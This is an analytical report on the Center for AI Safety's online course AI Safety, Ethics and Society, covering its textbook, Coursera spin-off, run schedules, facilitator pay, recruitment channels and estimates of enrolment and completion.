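# The AI Safety, Ethics and Society online course: format, participants and completion

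## The course, the textbook and the Coursera version

AI Safety, Ethics and Society is a free online course about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and how developers, governments and others might manage them. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, built it around a textbook and first ran it in the summer of 2024. Participants read the book, met weekly in small groups by video call, and finished with a project of their own.

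The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) carries out research, tries to bring new people into the field and argues publicly for safety standards. Its stated mission is to reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI, meaning harms to a whole society, such as large accidents, deliberate misuse or a loss of human control. Outside the field, people mostly know it for a short public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. More than 700 researchers and public figures signed the statement, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

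Its director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote the textbook and holds a doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Berkeley. In a notice to political scientists, *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, the Center also introduced him as an adviser to xAI and Scale AI. He therefore has a stake in the debates the book introduces, both as the head of an organisation that campaigns on AI risk and as an adviser to AI companies.

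The textbook, the facilitated course and the Coursera course have similar names. The textbook is *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. The facilitated course, which has live group sessions and which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) offers in separate scheduled intakes, or runs, is called AI Safety, Ethics and Society. The self-paced course on Coursera, a commercial platform for online courses, is called "Introduction to AI Safety". The Center's own websites add to the confusion. The book's site uses "this course" for the book and everything around it, and *CAIS Field Building*, a list of the Center's projects, puts the textbook and the online course in a single entry. Someone who tells an employer that they "did the CAIS course" could therefore mean any of the three, although only the facilitated course involved a facilitator and a project.

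### The textbook

Taylor & Francis published the book in 2024. The Center for AI Safety had already put the full text online for free when it announced the book and the first run of the course in *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a post adapted in part from the book's preface. There is also an audiobook on Spotify. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) assumes no technical knowledge of AI. It treats AI safety as a problem for society at large that machine learning cannot solve alone, and draws on engineering, economics and other fields. The Center said it wrote the book because the knowledge readers need was scattered across disciplines and no single text had combined it, but it cited no survey of other textbooks to support this claim.

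It has three parts and eight chapters:

- **AI and Societal-Scale Risks:** 1. Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks; 2. AI Fundamentals.
- **Safety:** 3. Single Agent Safety; 4. Safety Engineering; 5. Complex Systems.
- **Ethics and Society:** 6. Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics; 7. Collective Action Problems; 8. Governance.

The opening chapter informally describes scenarios in which AI causes a catastrophe, grouped under four headings: malicious use, in which people use AI to do harm; arms races, in which rival developers or armies push ahead too fast; organisational risks, which are accidents that result from how an institution works; and rogue AIs, which are systems that escape human control. Chapter 2 explains, without mathematics, how current systems work. It covers machine learning, deep learning and scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance relates to the computing power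 and data used to train it.

The chapters on safety begin with the individual system. Single Agent Safety covers opaqueness (nobody can easily tell why a model did what it did), proxy gaming (a system scores well on a measurable stand-in for a goal while missing the goal itself) and adversarial attacks (inputs crafted to make a system fail). Safety Engineering also covers the people and organisations around the system. It introduces safety culture, which should keep a company from putting profit ahead of caution, and methods for handling "tail events", which are very unlikely and very damaging. Complex Systems explains why it is hard to predict how an AI system, or the society that uses it, will respond to outside pressure.

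The last three chapters discuss what a safe system ought to do, and for whom. "Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics" covers proposals for giving AI systems good objectives and the difficulties with each. "Collective Action Problems" uses game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choice) and theories of bargaining and evolution to explain how several parties can each act sensibly and still end up in conflict. "Governance" covers rules set by companies, states and international treaties, and how widely access to powerful systems should spread.

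The Center roughly matches four categories of risk to chapters: malicious use to Governance, arms races to Collective Action Problems, organisational risks to Safety Engineering, and rogue AIs to Single Agent Safety. It acknowledges that the match is imperfect because many of the ideas apply to several scenarios. The chapters on Complex Systems and on Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics have no matching risk category. They are included because Hendrycks wanted to provide general tools for thinking as well as a list of dangers.

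The whole book shares that preference for general tools. The Center calls them "time-tested" frameworks, equally useful for reasoning about a person, a corporation, a state or an AI system, and hopes they will serve readers as the technology changes. That hope is reasonable for game theory and safety engineering, which don't depend on the latest models. It is less reasonable for the material on current systems, because examples of what AI can do date quickly. When the Center advertised the first run in 2024, it illustrated the state of the art with systems that beat the average doctor or lawyer in professional exams.

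### What the facilitated course adds

Anyone can read the book alone. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*, the prospectus for the 2024 run, lists four things that the facilitated course adds. Participants meet by video call for two hours a week in the same small group, and a facilitator leads the discussion. After the taught weeks, they spend four more on a personal project, with weekly check-ins and feedback. Those who attend the taught phase and submit a project receive a certificate. The Center also promises help with next steps, such as extending the project or applying for positions. The course takes around five hours a week, and the Center may turn down applicants.

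The prospectus lists four reasons to enrol. A diligent reader could get two of them from the free textbook: learning about a range of risks and understanding the core challenges across disciplines. The other two, connections with people who share the interest and guidance from a facilitator, come from the live course. The Center says its course differs from others on AI safety by covering a broader range of risks, including malicious use, accidents and "enfeeblement" (people coming to depend on AI until they lose abilities of their own), and by having stronger links to established fields such as safety engineering and complex systems theory. Both are features of the reading, so the textbook shares them.

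None of this shows that the additions work. The prospectus was written before the first run, so it describes only what was planned. The certificate requires attendance and a submitted project, but there is no exam or pass mark, so it is much better evidence that its holder took part than of how well they understood the eight chapters.

The 2024 course also reversed the order of the book's first two topics, teaching the fundamentals of AI in week 1 and catastrophic risks in week 2. This order is probably easier for people without a technical background.

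The Center also offers course material and participant support separately in its machine-learning courses. Its ML Safety Course is an online introduction to safety research for people who work on machine learning. Intro to ML Safety is a separate programme that gives selected people discussion groups, mentoring and a small stipend while they work through that course. Despite the similar titles, neither is part of AI Safety, Ethics and Society.

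### Introduction to AI Safety on Coursera

The Coursera course came more than two years after the first run. The Center for AI Safety publicised it in issue 83 of its *AI Safety Newsletter*, dated 13 October 2026, as a new course offering a free introduction to AI safety. The newsletter appears every two weeks, and no issue from June to September 2026 mentions the course in its title or subtitle, which suggests that it launched in late September or early October. Nobody who took the facilitated course in 2024 or 2025 could therefore have come to it through Coursera.

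On the book's site, Hendrycks recommends the Coursera version as a free course, "abridged and updated" from the textbook. Its three modules cover what AI can do today and what drives its progress, the major risks, and governance strategies. The Center for AI Safety, which lists the course on its home page as a partnership with Coursera, says the risks include malicious use, competitive pressures and loss of control, and that the governance strategies apply "across different scales". The two descriptions, compared with the textbook's chapters, suggest the following cuts.

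| Textbook chapter | Nearest match in the Coursera course |
|---|---|
| 1. Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks | Module on major risks |
| 2. AI Fundamentals | Module on what AI can do and what drives progress |
| 3. Single Agent Safety | No module; loss of control appears among the risks |
| 4. Safety Engineering | None named |
| 5. Complex Systems | None named |
| 6. Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics | None named |
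| 7. Collective Action Problems | No module; competitive pressures appear among the risks |
| 8. Governance | Module on governance strategies |

The matching relies on short summaries, and the module on risks could easily include a lesson on a topic such as safety culture, but the outline is fairly clear. The Coursera course keeps the textbook's two introductory chapters and its last one. The middle of the book, where Hendrycks draws on engineering, complexity theory and ethics, has no module of its own, and the word "ethics" is no longer in the title. The examples on the home page also omit organisational risk, one of the textbook's four risk categories. These are largely the parts that the Center promoted in 2024 as the distinctive strength of its approach. A learner who finishes the Coursera course will know the main worries about AI and the main proposals for governing it, but will probably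 have learned much less of the theory that the textbook offers for judging them.

The updating partly makes up for the cuts, because the short course keeps the chapters most likely to become outdated. For example, the same issue of the newsletter reports that on 29 September 2026 six American AI companies signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, which a governance chapter from 2024 could not cover. The Center's summaries are too brief to show whether the new governance module covers it.

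The Center does not give the course's length in hours in either description. It also does not explain whether or how the course assesses learners, or give an enrolment figure. The phrase "Training 1000+ future AI safety leaders" on the home page appears beside the facilitated course, AI Safety, Ethics and Society, and does not refer to the Coursera version, which has its own entry. Any later Coursera figure will also need careful interpretation, because signing up for a self-paced course takes far less commitment than joining a weekly group.

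### Reuse by university groups

Because the text is free, other organisations can build their own courses on it. AISIG, an AI safety group for students in the Dutch city of Groningen, did this soon after the Center's launch. In *Courses*, AISIG announced that it would teach AI Safety, Ethics, and Society in the academic year 2024–25. The course would replace AI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum that the group had taught over the previous two years to more than 40 students, from bachelor's to doctoral level. AISIG runs its courses independently of the University of Groningen.

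Like the Center's course, the Groningen version had weekly reading, a two-hour discussion with a facilitator, a final project and a certificate. Unlike the Center's students, AISIG's met in person and chose between a technical and a governance track, since most had either a technical or a legal background. The technical track had extra sessions on topics such as adversarial attacks and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network. The governance track spent the extra time on case studies of regulation. Students could join the track further from their own subject. AISIG selected participants by application and also planned a question-and-answer and networking event with AI safety experts.

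The extra technical sessions are the most informative part of the plan. The Center had written its material for people without a technical background, and a group with many technically trained students evidently thought it needed more technical content. AISIG's reason for switching is less informative. It praised the new course for going beyond control and misalignment to malicious use, accidents and enfeeblement, but the Center's prospectus makes the same point with the same examples. The switch shows that a group with two years of teaching experience found the argument persuasive before it had taught the new material.

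AISIG wrote the announcement before the course began and did not give a number of students. AISIG chose its students and taught them in its own sessions, so they are separate from the Center's participants.

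## How each run was organised, from the first session to the certificate

The Center for AI Safety announced four runs of the facilitated course between the summer of 2024 and the winter of 2025–26. Each was free and online and lasted about three months.

| Run | Dates | Application deadline | Taught phase | Project phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8 July to 4 October 2024 | 31 May 2024 | 9 weeks | 4 weeks |
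| Spring 2025 | 19 February to 9 May 2025 | 31 January (priority) and 5 February 2025 (final) | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Summer 2025 | 23 June to 14 September 2025 | 30 May 2025 | 8 weeks, by arithmetic | 4 weeks |
| Winter 2025 | 3 November 2025 to 1 February 2026 | 10 October 2025 | 8 or 9 weeks, by arithmetic | 4 weeks |

The dates of the last two runs span exactly 12 weeks for the summer run and 13 for the winter run. The Center for AI Safety said on its page of featured projects that participants spend the final four weeks on a project, which leaves eight weeks of teaching in the summer and nine in the winter. The winter run crossed Christmas and New Year, however, so its extra week may have been a holiday.

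The 2024 run began in early July, but the Center for AI Safety called it the previous year's "fall session" when it announced the spring 2025 run in *AI Safety Newsletter #46*. People who say they took the course in "summer 2024" and people who say "fall 2024" were almost certainly in the same run.

The Center for AI Safety's own pages confirm the winter run less well than the three runs before it. The newsletter described the 2024 run after it had finished, and the Center later featured projects from the spring and summer 2025 runs. The Center sent out a notice of the winter run on 3 October 2025, a month before the start, but had not featured any of its projects by May 2026. The run probably went ahead, since the Center had held the three earlier ones.

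### Whether the course still admits people

The facilitated course was probably not admitting anyone in late November 2026. No run after the winter one has been found, and by 22 November 2026 it had been over for 42 weeks. The longest earlier gap between runs, from October 2024 to February 2025, was just under 20 weeks, and in 2025 the Center left about seven weeks between the end of one run and the start of the next. On 22 November the home page of the book's site still had Hendrycks's recommendation of the self-paced Coursera course, with no dates or application form for group sessions.

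The newsletter points to the same conclusion. The subtitle of an early 2025 issue mentioned the spring run. In the twelve issues the Center for AI Safety published between June and late November 2026, the only course mentioned in a title or subtitle is the new introductory course on Coursera. This is weaker evidence than the long gap, because an issue could announce a new intake without mentioning it in the subtitle, and a spring 2026 run would have been announced before June.

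A few signs suggest that the course may not have ended. In December 2025 the Center for AI Safety listed the textbook and online course among its active projects, but the winter run was then under way. The list may also have been out of date, since it still included a call for questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level academic questions for AI models that the Center had introduced in early 2025. In May 2026 the menu on the book's site still had a "Join the course" link, and the Center's home page has kept an entry for the facilitated course beside the one for Coursera. Neither gave dates, and both could easily have been left in place after the course ended. Still, the lack of new dates is not a formal closure, and the Center could start again quickly, since in spring 2025 it needed only two weeks between the final deadline and the first day of teaching.

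### Applying and joining a group

The Center wrote its course pages and notices before each run, so they are good evidence of the course's design but cannot show how the sessions went.

The spring 2025 run had two application deadlines, and the Center for AI Safety gave preference to people who met the earlier one, 31 January. Applicants with a lot of machine-learning experience could ask in their application to skip the first week. Accepted applicants confirmed when they were free, and the Center then set the day and hour of each group's weekly call.

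The course therefore had no common timetable. This helped people who had jobs or lived in different time zones, but applicants had to commit to three months of weekly calls before they knew when the calls would be. Between the final deadline and the first day, the Center had to choose participants, collect their availability and form the groups. In 2024 it allowed more than five weeks for this. After a rushed two weeks in spring 2025, it settled on 24 days for both the summer and winter runs.

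### A taught week

Before each weekly group call, the civil servant spent two to three hours on assigned readings, lectures and other course material. The course had eight taught weeks and the textbook has eight chapters, so she covered roughly a chapter a week.

Participants studied the material on their own before each live session. The Center described the session as a chance to raise questions, compare and debate perspectives, and get to know the other members of the group, with no mention of a lecture. As in many seminars, the quality of the discussion depended on how well people had prepared. The Center recorded attendance each week but described no check on whether participants had done the reading.

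The first week of the spring run, called the AI Fundamentals Week, was shorter than the others. It ran from Wednesday 19 to Sunday 23 February 2025 and covered the textbook's AI Fundamentals chapter, with about five hours of work for those who took it. The Center considered the course suitable for people of all backgrounds but said that some knowledge of basic machine-learning ideas would be useful throughout, and it used this week to teach them.

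### The project and the certificate

The civil servant could choose any topic related to the course for her project and spend as much time on it as she liked. The Center for AI Safety offered a list of suggestions and gave two examples: a short report on a specific question about AI's impacts, or a critique of a claim about AI safety that the participant disagreed with. When the Center launched the course in 2024, it described the project as a way for participants to extend their knowledge and support their next steps, for instance with a brief research exercise.

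Her group's weekly check-ins lasted one to two hours, and at the end she shared her project with the other participants. In 2025 the Center added recognition for "best projects" and "honorable mentions" from the spring and summer runs.

To earn the certificate, participants had to attend the taught phase and submit a project, which was a low and rather loosely defined requirement. The Center for AI Safety gave no minimum number of sessions, so it is unclear whether somebody who missed two of the eight still qualified. The rule did not include the check-ins during the project phase, and the Center set no length or standard for the project's output. Taken literally, the rule would give the same certificate to a participant who wrote two pages in an afternoon and to one who spent the full four weeks building working software. For the summer and winter runs of 2025, the Center wrote only that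 it awarded the certificate "upon completion", which suggests that it had not changed the rule.

The two conditions make the certificate more than proof of having signed up. A participant had to attend regularly for about two months and then, after the discussions had ended, complete a project alone. People who drop out of free courses often do so when fixed weekly sessions give way to work they must organise themselves. The weekly calls during the project phase seem a sensible way to address that problem.

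### How many hours the course took

At the advertised five hours a week, the 13-week 2024 run would take about 65 hours. The 12-week spring 2025 run would take about 60, or about 55 for a participant who skipped the AI Fundamentals Week.

The Center's figures for the separate parts of the taught phase add up to a slightly lower total. Two to three hours of preparation and a two-hour session make four to five hours a week, or 32 to 40 hours over eight weeks. Another reason the 2024 total of 65 hours is probably a little high is that the first of the nine taught weeks was an ice-breaker, in which participants introduced themselves and presumably had little or nothing to read.

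The time spent on the project phase is harder to estimate, since participants decided how much to put in. At five hours a week it would total 20 hours, including four to eight hours of group calls. That leaves 12 to 16 hours, or about two working days, to choose a question, read about it and write. Somebody who already knew the subject could write a well-argued essay in that time, but it is not nearly enough for original research by somebody who met the subject eight weeks earlier. Participants who produced something larger must have worked well beyond the advertised hours or brought work that they had already begun.

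In spring 2025, a participant who attended every live call spent 16 hours in taught sessions and four to eight in project sessions. The other 36 to 40 of the advertised 60 hours were for independent work.

### What changed after 2024

The taught phase went from nine weeks in 2024 to eight in spring 2025, probably without a cut in content. The 2024 run had opened with the ice-breaker, followed by eight sessions on the course material. The spring run dropped the separate week for introductions and started directly with the fundamentals of AI, so participants had to introduce themselves in that first session.

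A second possible change was that, for spring 2025, the Center for AI Safety let applicants with machine-learning experience ask to skip the AI Fundamentals Week. The Center had not mentioned this option in its 2024 launch post. The Groningen group planned for a similar mix of backgrounds by splitting its students into two tracks. Under the Center's approach, beginners learn the basics during that week, and everyone then studies the same material.

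A single course is cheaper to run than two tracks, because the Center needs only one syllabus and one set of sessions, and it keeps people from different professions in the same discussions. It offers less to specialists, though. A machine-learning engineer who skipped the first week saved five hours but got no harder material in its place, so the project was the main chance to work at their own level. They also missed the first meeting, and the course had just dropped its ice-breaker.

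The visible changes after spring 2025 were small. The advertised workload stayed at about five hours a week, the project phase still lasted four weeks, and the course still offered a certificate.

### Facilitators

When the Center for AI Safety recruited facilitators for the 2024 run, it told them that great facilitators "make the difference between an outstanding experience and an average one". If that is true, two participants in the same run could have had quite different experiences, depending on who led their group.

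The Center chose its facilitators through a two-stage application. Those it invited filled in an enrolment form and registered for an orientation session, held the week before the course started. The Center described no other formal training. While they taught, facilitators had a weekly check-in with the Center, a Slack channel for trading questions and ideas, and a course manager they could call. The Center also gave them examples of how to run each session, which they could adapt to their groups.

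Each week, a facilitator read the material, ran the two-hour discussion, followed up on anything that came out of it and sent in an attendance report. The certificate depended on attendance, and the Center had no other reliable way to check it. In the project phase, the facilitator ran weekly check-ins and had no new material to prepare.

The Center estimated that leading a group would take about five hours a week for 14 weeks, presumably the 13 weeks of the run plus the orientation week. It paid $1,000 for one group, after the course had ended, and $500 for each additional group. For 70 hours of work, $1,000 is about $14 an hour. The Center's breakdown suggests a lighter load, with five hours in each of the eight main weeks and two to three in each project week. That totals 48 to 52 hours, excluding the orientation and the ice-breaker, and brings the pay closer to $20 an hour. A second group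 did not require repeating the reading, but it added at least 20 hours of live sessions, so the extra $500 came to $25 an hour or less. This is modest pay for someone qualified to lead discussions on topics from neural networks to international treaties. The Center was probably relying on people who cared about the subject and would have accepted little or nothing.

The Center for AI Safety could not pay stipends to people living in China, India, Russia and several other countries, according to its *CAIS Stipend Terms and Conditions*, although they were welcome to take part. Elsewhere outside the United States, it withheld 30 per cent for American tax unless a treaty provided otherwise, which would reduce a $1,000 stipend to $700. The Center could also change the size and number of stipends at any time, so the 2024 rates may not have applied to later runs.

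The Center promised spring 2025 participants an "experienced facilitator" but did not say whether that meant experience in teaching, AI safety or the course itself. People who had led a group in 2024 would have been the obvious candidates.

The Center called the groups small, but neither its call for facilitators nor its spring 2025 course page included a number. This is a more serious gap because the course was built on discussion. If the facilitator said nothing, each person in a two-hour session could speak for 20 minutes in a group of six, but only ten in a group of twelve.

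## Whom the course was meant for and how it recruited

The course relied heavily on discussion, so it mattered who took part. The Center for AI Safety described its intended audience broadly, advertised in a few specific places, and published almost nothing about the participants.

### The stated audience

The Center for AI Safety launched the course in 2024 for students and professionals who wanted to explore the main difficulties of keeping powerful AI systems safe, ethical and useful to society. It expected the course to be most useful to people wondering how they could contribute, through research or another career, and it wrote the material for a non-technical audience. These groups overlap and together exclude few people.

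Elsewhere the Center for AI Safety sounded more selective. Its call for facilitators told applicants that by leading a group they could increase the number of "talented people" able to help reduce the risks of advanced AI. The notice for spring 2025 promised "exceptional participants", and the Center's home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, calls them "future AI safety leaders". Anyone could apply, but the Center's main purpose was to bring capable people into a field that it thought too small, and informing the general public seems to have been secondary.

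The careers advice on the book's site, the Center for AI Safety's *Take action*, shows most clearly which capable people the Center had in mind. Besides machine-learning engineers, it wanted economists, lawyers, computer hardware specialists, experts in policy, international relations, cybersecurity and biosecurity, people who knew China's research institutions, and journalists and other communicators. It gave a reason for each. Economists, for example, could forecast the effects of AI on the economy, a subject on which research had barely begun, and hardware specialists could help design ways of governing advanced chips. It also urged machine-learning specialists to consider policy work, where technical understanding is scarce.

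This was advice to readers of the textbook, and the Center did not require participants to come from any of these professions. Still, the list fits the book, which has as many chapters on ethics, conflict and governance as on the safety of AI systems.

### Entry requirements

For the 2024 run, the Center for AI Safety assumed no technical knowledge and asked for no degree or particular occupation. Applicants could live anywhere but needed a reliable internet connection, a webcam and at least five free hours a week. The Center expected some of them to know the subject already. It planned to group people by experience and, if enough applicants were interested, to run an advanced track without the weeks on AI fundamentals and catastrophic risks.

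In 2024 the Center said the course assumed no prior knowledge. It advised spring 2025 applicants that some knowledge of machine learning would be useful. The course remained open to everyone, but the new advice may have changed who applied. A political scientist, for example, might have wondered whether a single week of preparation was enough. The Center did not explain the new wording. Beginners may have struggled in the first run, or the Center may only have been more candid about a course that had always been easier for people who knew how a neural network learns.

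By contrast, the Center for AI Safety's 2022 course, Introduction to ML Safety, required a background in deep learning, multivariate differential calculus, and either linear algebra or introductory statistics. The center intended it for people heading into technical research, and the center's *Intro to ML Safety Virtual Program* confirms this for a later run. The prerequisites excluded most of the economists, lawyers and policy specialists whom the center later hoped to attract.

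### The newsletter and a popular blog

The Center for AI Safety's cheapest way of finding applicants was its own newsletter, which had more than 24,000 subscribers by the end of 2024. The first run of the course had 240 participants, equal to about 1% of that number. In the issue announcing the spring 2025 run, the Center said the course would prepare participants to deal with problems such as groups outside government using AI to do harm, and competition between countries wearing down safety standards. Both examples come from security and foreign policy, whereas in 2024 the Center had introduced the course with a more general list of accidents, misuse and loss of control.

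The psychiatrist Scott Alexander also announced the course twice on Astral Codex Ten, his blog, which often discusses AI risk. In 2024 he warned readers not to assume that a "virtual" course would be easy, because it had group sessions and "graded projects". The Center's own description, however, mentioned feedback on projects but no grades. In January 2025 he gave the dates of the spring run and added that people could download the textbook instead.

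Alexander's second notice included a recommendation. He had seen "a decent number of people" enter the field through courses like this one. He thought such a course didn't prepare anyone completely, but taught people enough to know where to go next. He follows the field closely, but he gave no numbers and was talking about introductory courses in general. His impression is also subject to a selection effect, because he would hear about people who took a course and stayed in the field, but seldom about those who went back to their old work.

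Both channels favoured people who already cared about AI safety. People who subscribe to a newsletter on the subject, or read a blog that regularly covers it, have probably met the main arguments before. They make keen participants, but the Center needed other channels to reach people, such as economists or trade lawyers, who had never thought about AI risk.

### Two messages to political scientists

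The best evidence that the Center tried to recruit outside these circles is a pair of nearly identical messages to the mailing list of the European Political Science Association. Anders Edson, a programme associate at the Center, sent the first on 17 May 2025 for the summer run and the second on 3 October 2025 for the winter run. In both, he wrote that the Center was looking for academics and professionals in political science and international relations.

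In the Center for AI Safety's first message, Edson argued that economic and military uses of AI could upset the balance of power between states and threaten peace. People who study or practise international politics therefore had a "unique opportunity" to use their expertise to shape global norms and promote stability and cooperation. He said the course would help more experts in relevant fields apply their skills to AI safety, and he did not suggest that political scientists should retrain as engineers.

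This pitch suits its audience. It starts from war and power, which scholars of international relations study, and leaves out rogue AI systems and human extinction, the subjects for which the Center is best known and which a sceptical academic might find speculative. The textbook's chapters on collective action and governance also support the pitch. But these scholars would already know much of that material and would have learned more from the chapters on how AI works and on safety engineering, subjects Edson did not mention.

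He also did not mention that the course assumed no technical knowledge, which is probably the first thing a political scientist would want to know. He called the format "fully online and flexible" but left out the weekly two-hour call and the project. A busy academic could easily have taken the course for a set of recorded lectures, and would have learned otherwise only from the course page or after applying.

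The one notable difference between the messages is how they describe Dan Hendrycks. In May, Edson listed Hendrycks's positions at the Center for AI Safety, xAI and Scale AI and added that Hendrycks had created MMLU, a widely used test of AI models' academic knowledge. In October the Center left out MMLU, the only research achievement in the description, without giving a reason. The name may have meant little to political scientists, or the test may have become less impressive, since the Center had written in January that models were scoring too highly on it for the results to be informative. Readers of the October version learned Hendrycks's positions, two of them with companies that sell AI products or services, but had to follow a link to his list of publications to judge him as a scholar.

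The Center gave little time to reply, writing 13 days before the deadline in May and seven days before it in October. It may have written again in October because the first message had brought in good applicants, or just as easily because email is free to send. The Center published no count of applications from the list.

### Economists, lawyers, philosophers and government staff

No similar notice of the course to economists, lawyers or philosophers has been found. This is weak evidence that none was sent, because most professional mailing lists have private archives. Edson's text also looks like a template that the Center could have sent to many political science associations.

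The Center for AI Safety did look for scholars in these fields, but for other programmes. In 2023 it held an in-person fellowship for academic philosophers. In 2026 it invited researchers in economics, law, international relations and neighbouring subjects to spend three months in San Francisco on its funded AI and Society Fellowship, and a notice of this fellowship appeared on a media-law website at the University of North Carolina. For an established legal scholar, paid time to do original research was a much better offer than an unpaid introductory course. The Center may have decided to focus on recruiting these groups for the fellowships.

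Whether it wrote to government departments about the course is unclear. Edson's phrase "academics and professionals" would cover diplomats and ministry analysts, but they are less likely than university researchers to be on an academic association's list.

### Who could get in

For the spring 2025 run, the Center gave preference to people who applied by 31 January, ahead of the final deadline of 5 February. This suited an organiser in a hurry but favoured people who heard about the course early. The newsletter announcing the run reported on President Trump's first days in office, so it cannot have appeared before 20 January, and its readers had at most 11 days to meet the earlier date. Alexander's notice, which the archive dates to 27 January, gave only the final deadline, so blog readers who relied on it could apply after 31 January without knowing they had missed the preference.

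It is unclear how much the preference for early applicants mattered, because the Center did not publish how many people it turned away or whether an early application outweighed a strong one. The preference would have made a difference only if the course was full. In that case, it would have helped people who already followed the Center's work and hurt those who heard about the course second-hand, who were more likely to come from the other disciplines that the Center said it wanted. The two messages to political scientists named only one deadline each, so the Center may have dropped the preference after the spring.

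The online format opened the course to people who could not attend the fellowships. Few people with a permanent job or small children can move to San Francisco for three months, but many can join a video call one evening a week and read at the weekend. The course cost nothing, required no visa and let participants keep working or studying. For an official in Nairobi or a teacher in rural Poland, it may have been the only realistic way to study the subject in a group.

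Tuition was free, but the course asked participants for five hours a week. The Center had called the same weekly hours a large commitment in 2022 for Introduction to ML Safety and, to remove financial barriers, had paid $1,000 to those who completed that course and could legally work in the United States. AI Safety, Ethics and Society lasted about a month longer, but the Center advertised no payment to participants. The terms therefore suited students, salaried professionals with predictable hours and people already thinking about a career change much better than shift workers, carers or anyone with a poor internet connection.

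### Who came

The Center for AI Safety has not published a breakdown of participants by occupation, country or field. Its review of the year, *AISN #45* (2024), gives only the number of people in the first run. The Center gave more detail about a workshop on the governance of computing power, which had 20 participants, 14 of them professors who specialised in hardware security. An advertisement for the next run of the course mentions "diverse disciplines and countries", which may well be accurate but could also describe a group drawn from only two departments.

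The Center almost certainly has better information, since it must have asked about people's backgrounds to group them by experience and let some skip the first week. A table of participants' occupations and countries would show whether the course reached the economists and policy specialists it was seeking or mostly attracted people who already worked with computers.

The only participants named so far are the eight whose projects the Center for AI Safety featured from the spring and summer runs of 2025. The Center did not give their occupations. Some of the titles suggest a technical background, such as one on the Gauss-Newton method, a mathematical technique for optimisation, under adversarial attack. Others concern China's computing power or the protection of insiders at AI companies. Both of the "best projects" from the summer run were technical, although the Center had advertised that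 run to political scientists. But the Center picked these eight for the quality of their work, so they are weak evidence of the mix of people in the groups, and a project's subject is an unreliable guide to its author's job.

The Center hoped to attract policy staff, but it has not identified any official, legislative aide or ministry analyst as a participant in its newsletters, course pages or list of featured projects. The civil servant whose weekly reading and project illustrated the course format is an invented example. Some government employees probably did take part, given the number of places and the subject, and a CV or professional profile could easily confirm it.

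## Enrolment and completion figures

The Center for AI Safety has published two totals for people taking the facilitated course: 240 in 2024, and more than 1,000 trained, according to its home page. It has not published the number of applicants, the acceptance rate or the number of certificates for any run. Outsiders can therefore make a reasonable estimate of how many people took the course, but they have to infer how many finished it from similar courses.

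### The 240 participants of 2024

The figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's review of 2024. A few weeks later, the Center gave the same figure for the "fall session", its other name for the run from July to October. This supports the view that the course ran only once that year, because the review covered everything the course had done in 2024, and a separate summer run would have made its total larger than the fall figure.

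It is unclear whether the Center counted as participants everyone it admitted, everyone it put into a group, or everyone who came to at least one call. These numbers can differ widely in a free course. AIS Collab Germany, which organises introductory discussion courses on AI safety for students and professionals, reported 118 applicants in winter 2023, of whom only 63 ever came to a session. In summer 2024 it accepted 82 people, and 60 came.

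The number of people who joined any call was probably closer to the Center's figure of 240 than to the 128 to 176 expected if that figure counted admissions and people failed to turn up at similar rates. In spring 2025 the Center formed its groups only after accepted applicants had confirmed their availability, so people who had lost interest could drop out by not replying. If it did the same in 2024 and counted participants after forming the groups, the count would already have excluded most of the people who weren't going to turn up. Similarly, the Collab accepted 312 people in spring 2025 but assigned only 236 to groups.

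### "Training 1000+ future AI safety leaders"

On the home page, the Center for AI Safety gives no period for the figure of 1,000 and does not say whether those people applied, took part or finished.

The figure of 1,000 best fits a count of participants. If the Center counted participants, and all of them came from the four known runs, then subtracting the 240 from 2024 leaves 760 for the spring, summer and winter runs of 2025, or about 253 each. That would require little growth, only 13 or 14 more people per run than in 2024.

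The Center could also easily have found enough facilitators. The Better Futures Fellowship, a nine-week online course with a similar format, puts four to eight people in each group. With groups of that size, the 2024 run needed 30 to 60 groups, and a run of 253 participants would have needed 32 to 64. If the Center kept paying facilitators at most $1,000 a group, as it did in 2024, stipends for 64 groups would have totalled at most $64,000.

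The average for the later runs depends more on how many runs there were. The winter run is the least well documented of the four, and without it the spring and summer runs would have needed 380 people each, almost 60% more than the first run. If there was also a fifth run that the Center did not advertise widely, the average falls to 190.

The figure of a thousand probably counts participants rather than applicants. A thousand applicants over four runs would average 250 per run, and the first run alone had 240 participants, so either the Center accepted almost everybody or the later runs were much smaller. Neither fits well with its preference for early applicants in spring 2025, which would have been pointless if there were places to spare. The word "training" also suits people who took the course much better than people who only applied.

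A thousand completers would mean very fast growth. If half of all participants finished, the course had 2,000 participants, 1,760 of them in the three later runs. That is an average of about 587 a run, nearly two and a half times the 240 in the first. The Center had good reason to publicise such growth but never mentioned it.

So the four runs most likely had slightly more than 1,000 participants, though promotional counts tend to use the most generous definition available. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety whose teaching material the Collab used, advertised that the Collab served "300+ students" in the second quarter of 2025, but a separate CeSIA list of courses using that material gave 236 participants in more than 30 countries. Both figures are defensible, since the Collab accepted 312 people and placed 236, but the larger one includes 76 people who never joined a group. If the Center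 also counted everyone it accepted and lost people at the same rate, about 750 of its 1,000 participants joined a group.

The Better Futures Fellowship also claims "1000+ participants", from 11 rounds of various AI safety courses. This total is separate from the Center's, although the two are easy to confuse.

### How many people applied

The Center did not report how many people applied, which is a little surprising because the same year-end review gave both the number of papers submitted to its NeurIPS workshop (51) and the number accepted (34). Acceptance rates for similar courses have varied so much that the figure of 240 participants is almost useless for estimating demand.

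The Collab accepted 82 of 83 applicants in summer 2024 and 312 of 372 (84%) in spring 2025. BlueDot Impact, which created the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum that the Groningen group stopped using in 2024, appears to have been much stricter, at least with people who came through advertisements. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) reported that BlueDot's LinkedIn advertisements cost £75.83 per application and £227.59 per accepted application. These figures imply that BlueDot accepted about one in three applicants who came through LinkedIn advertisements, and the same calculation for Twitter gives about two in five.

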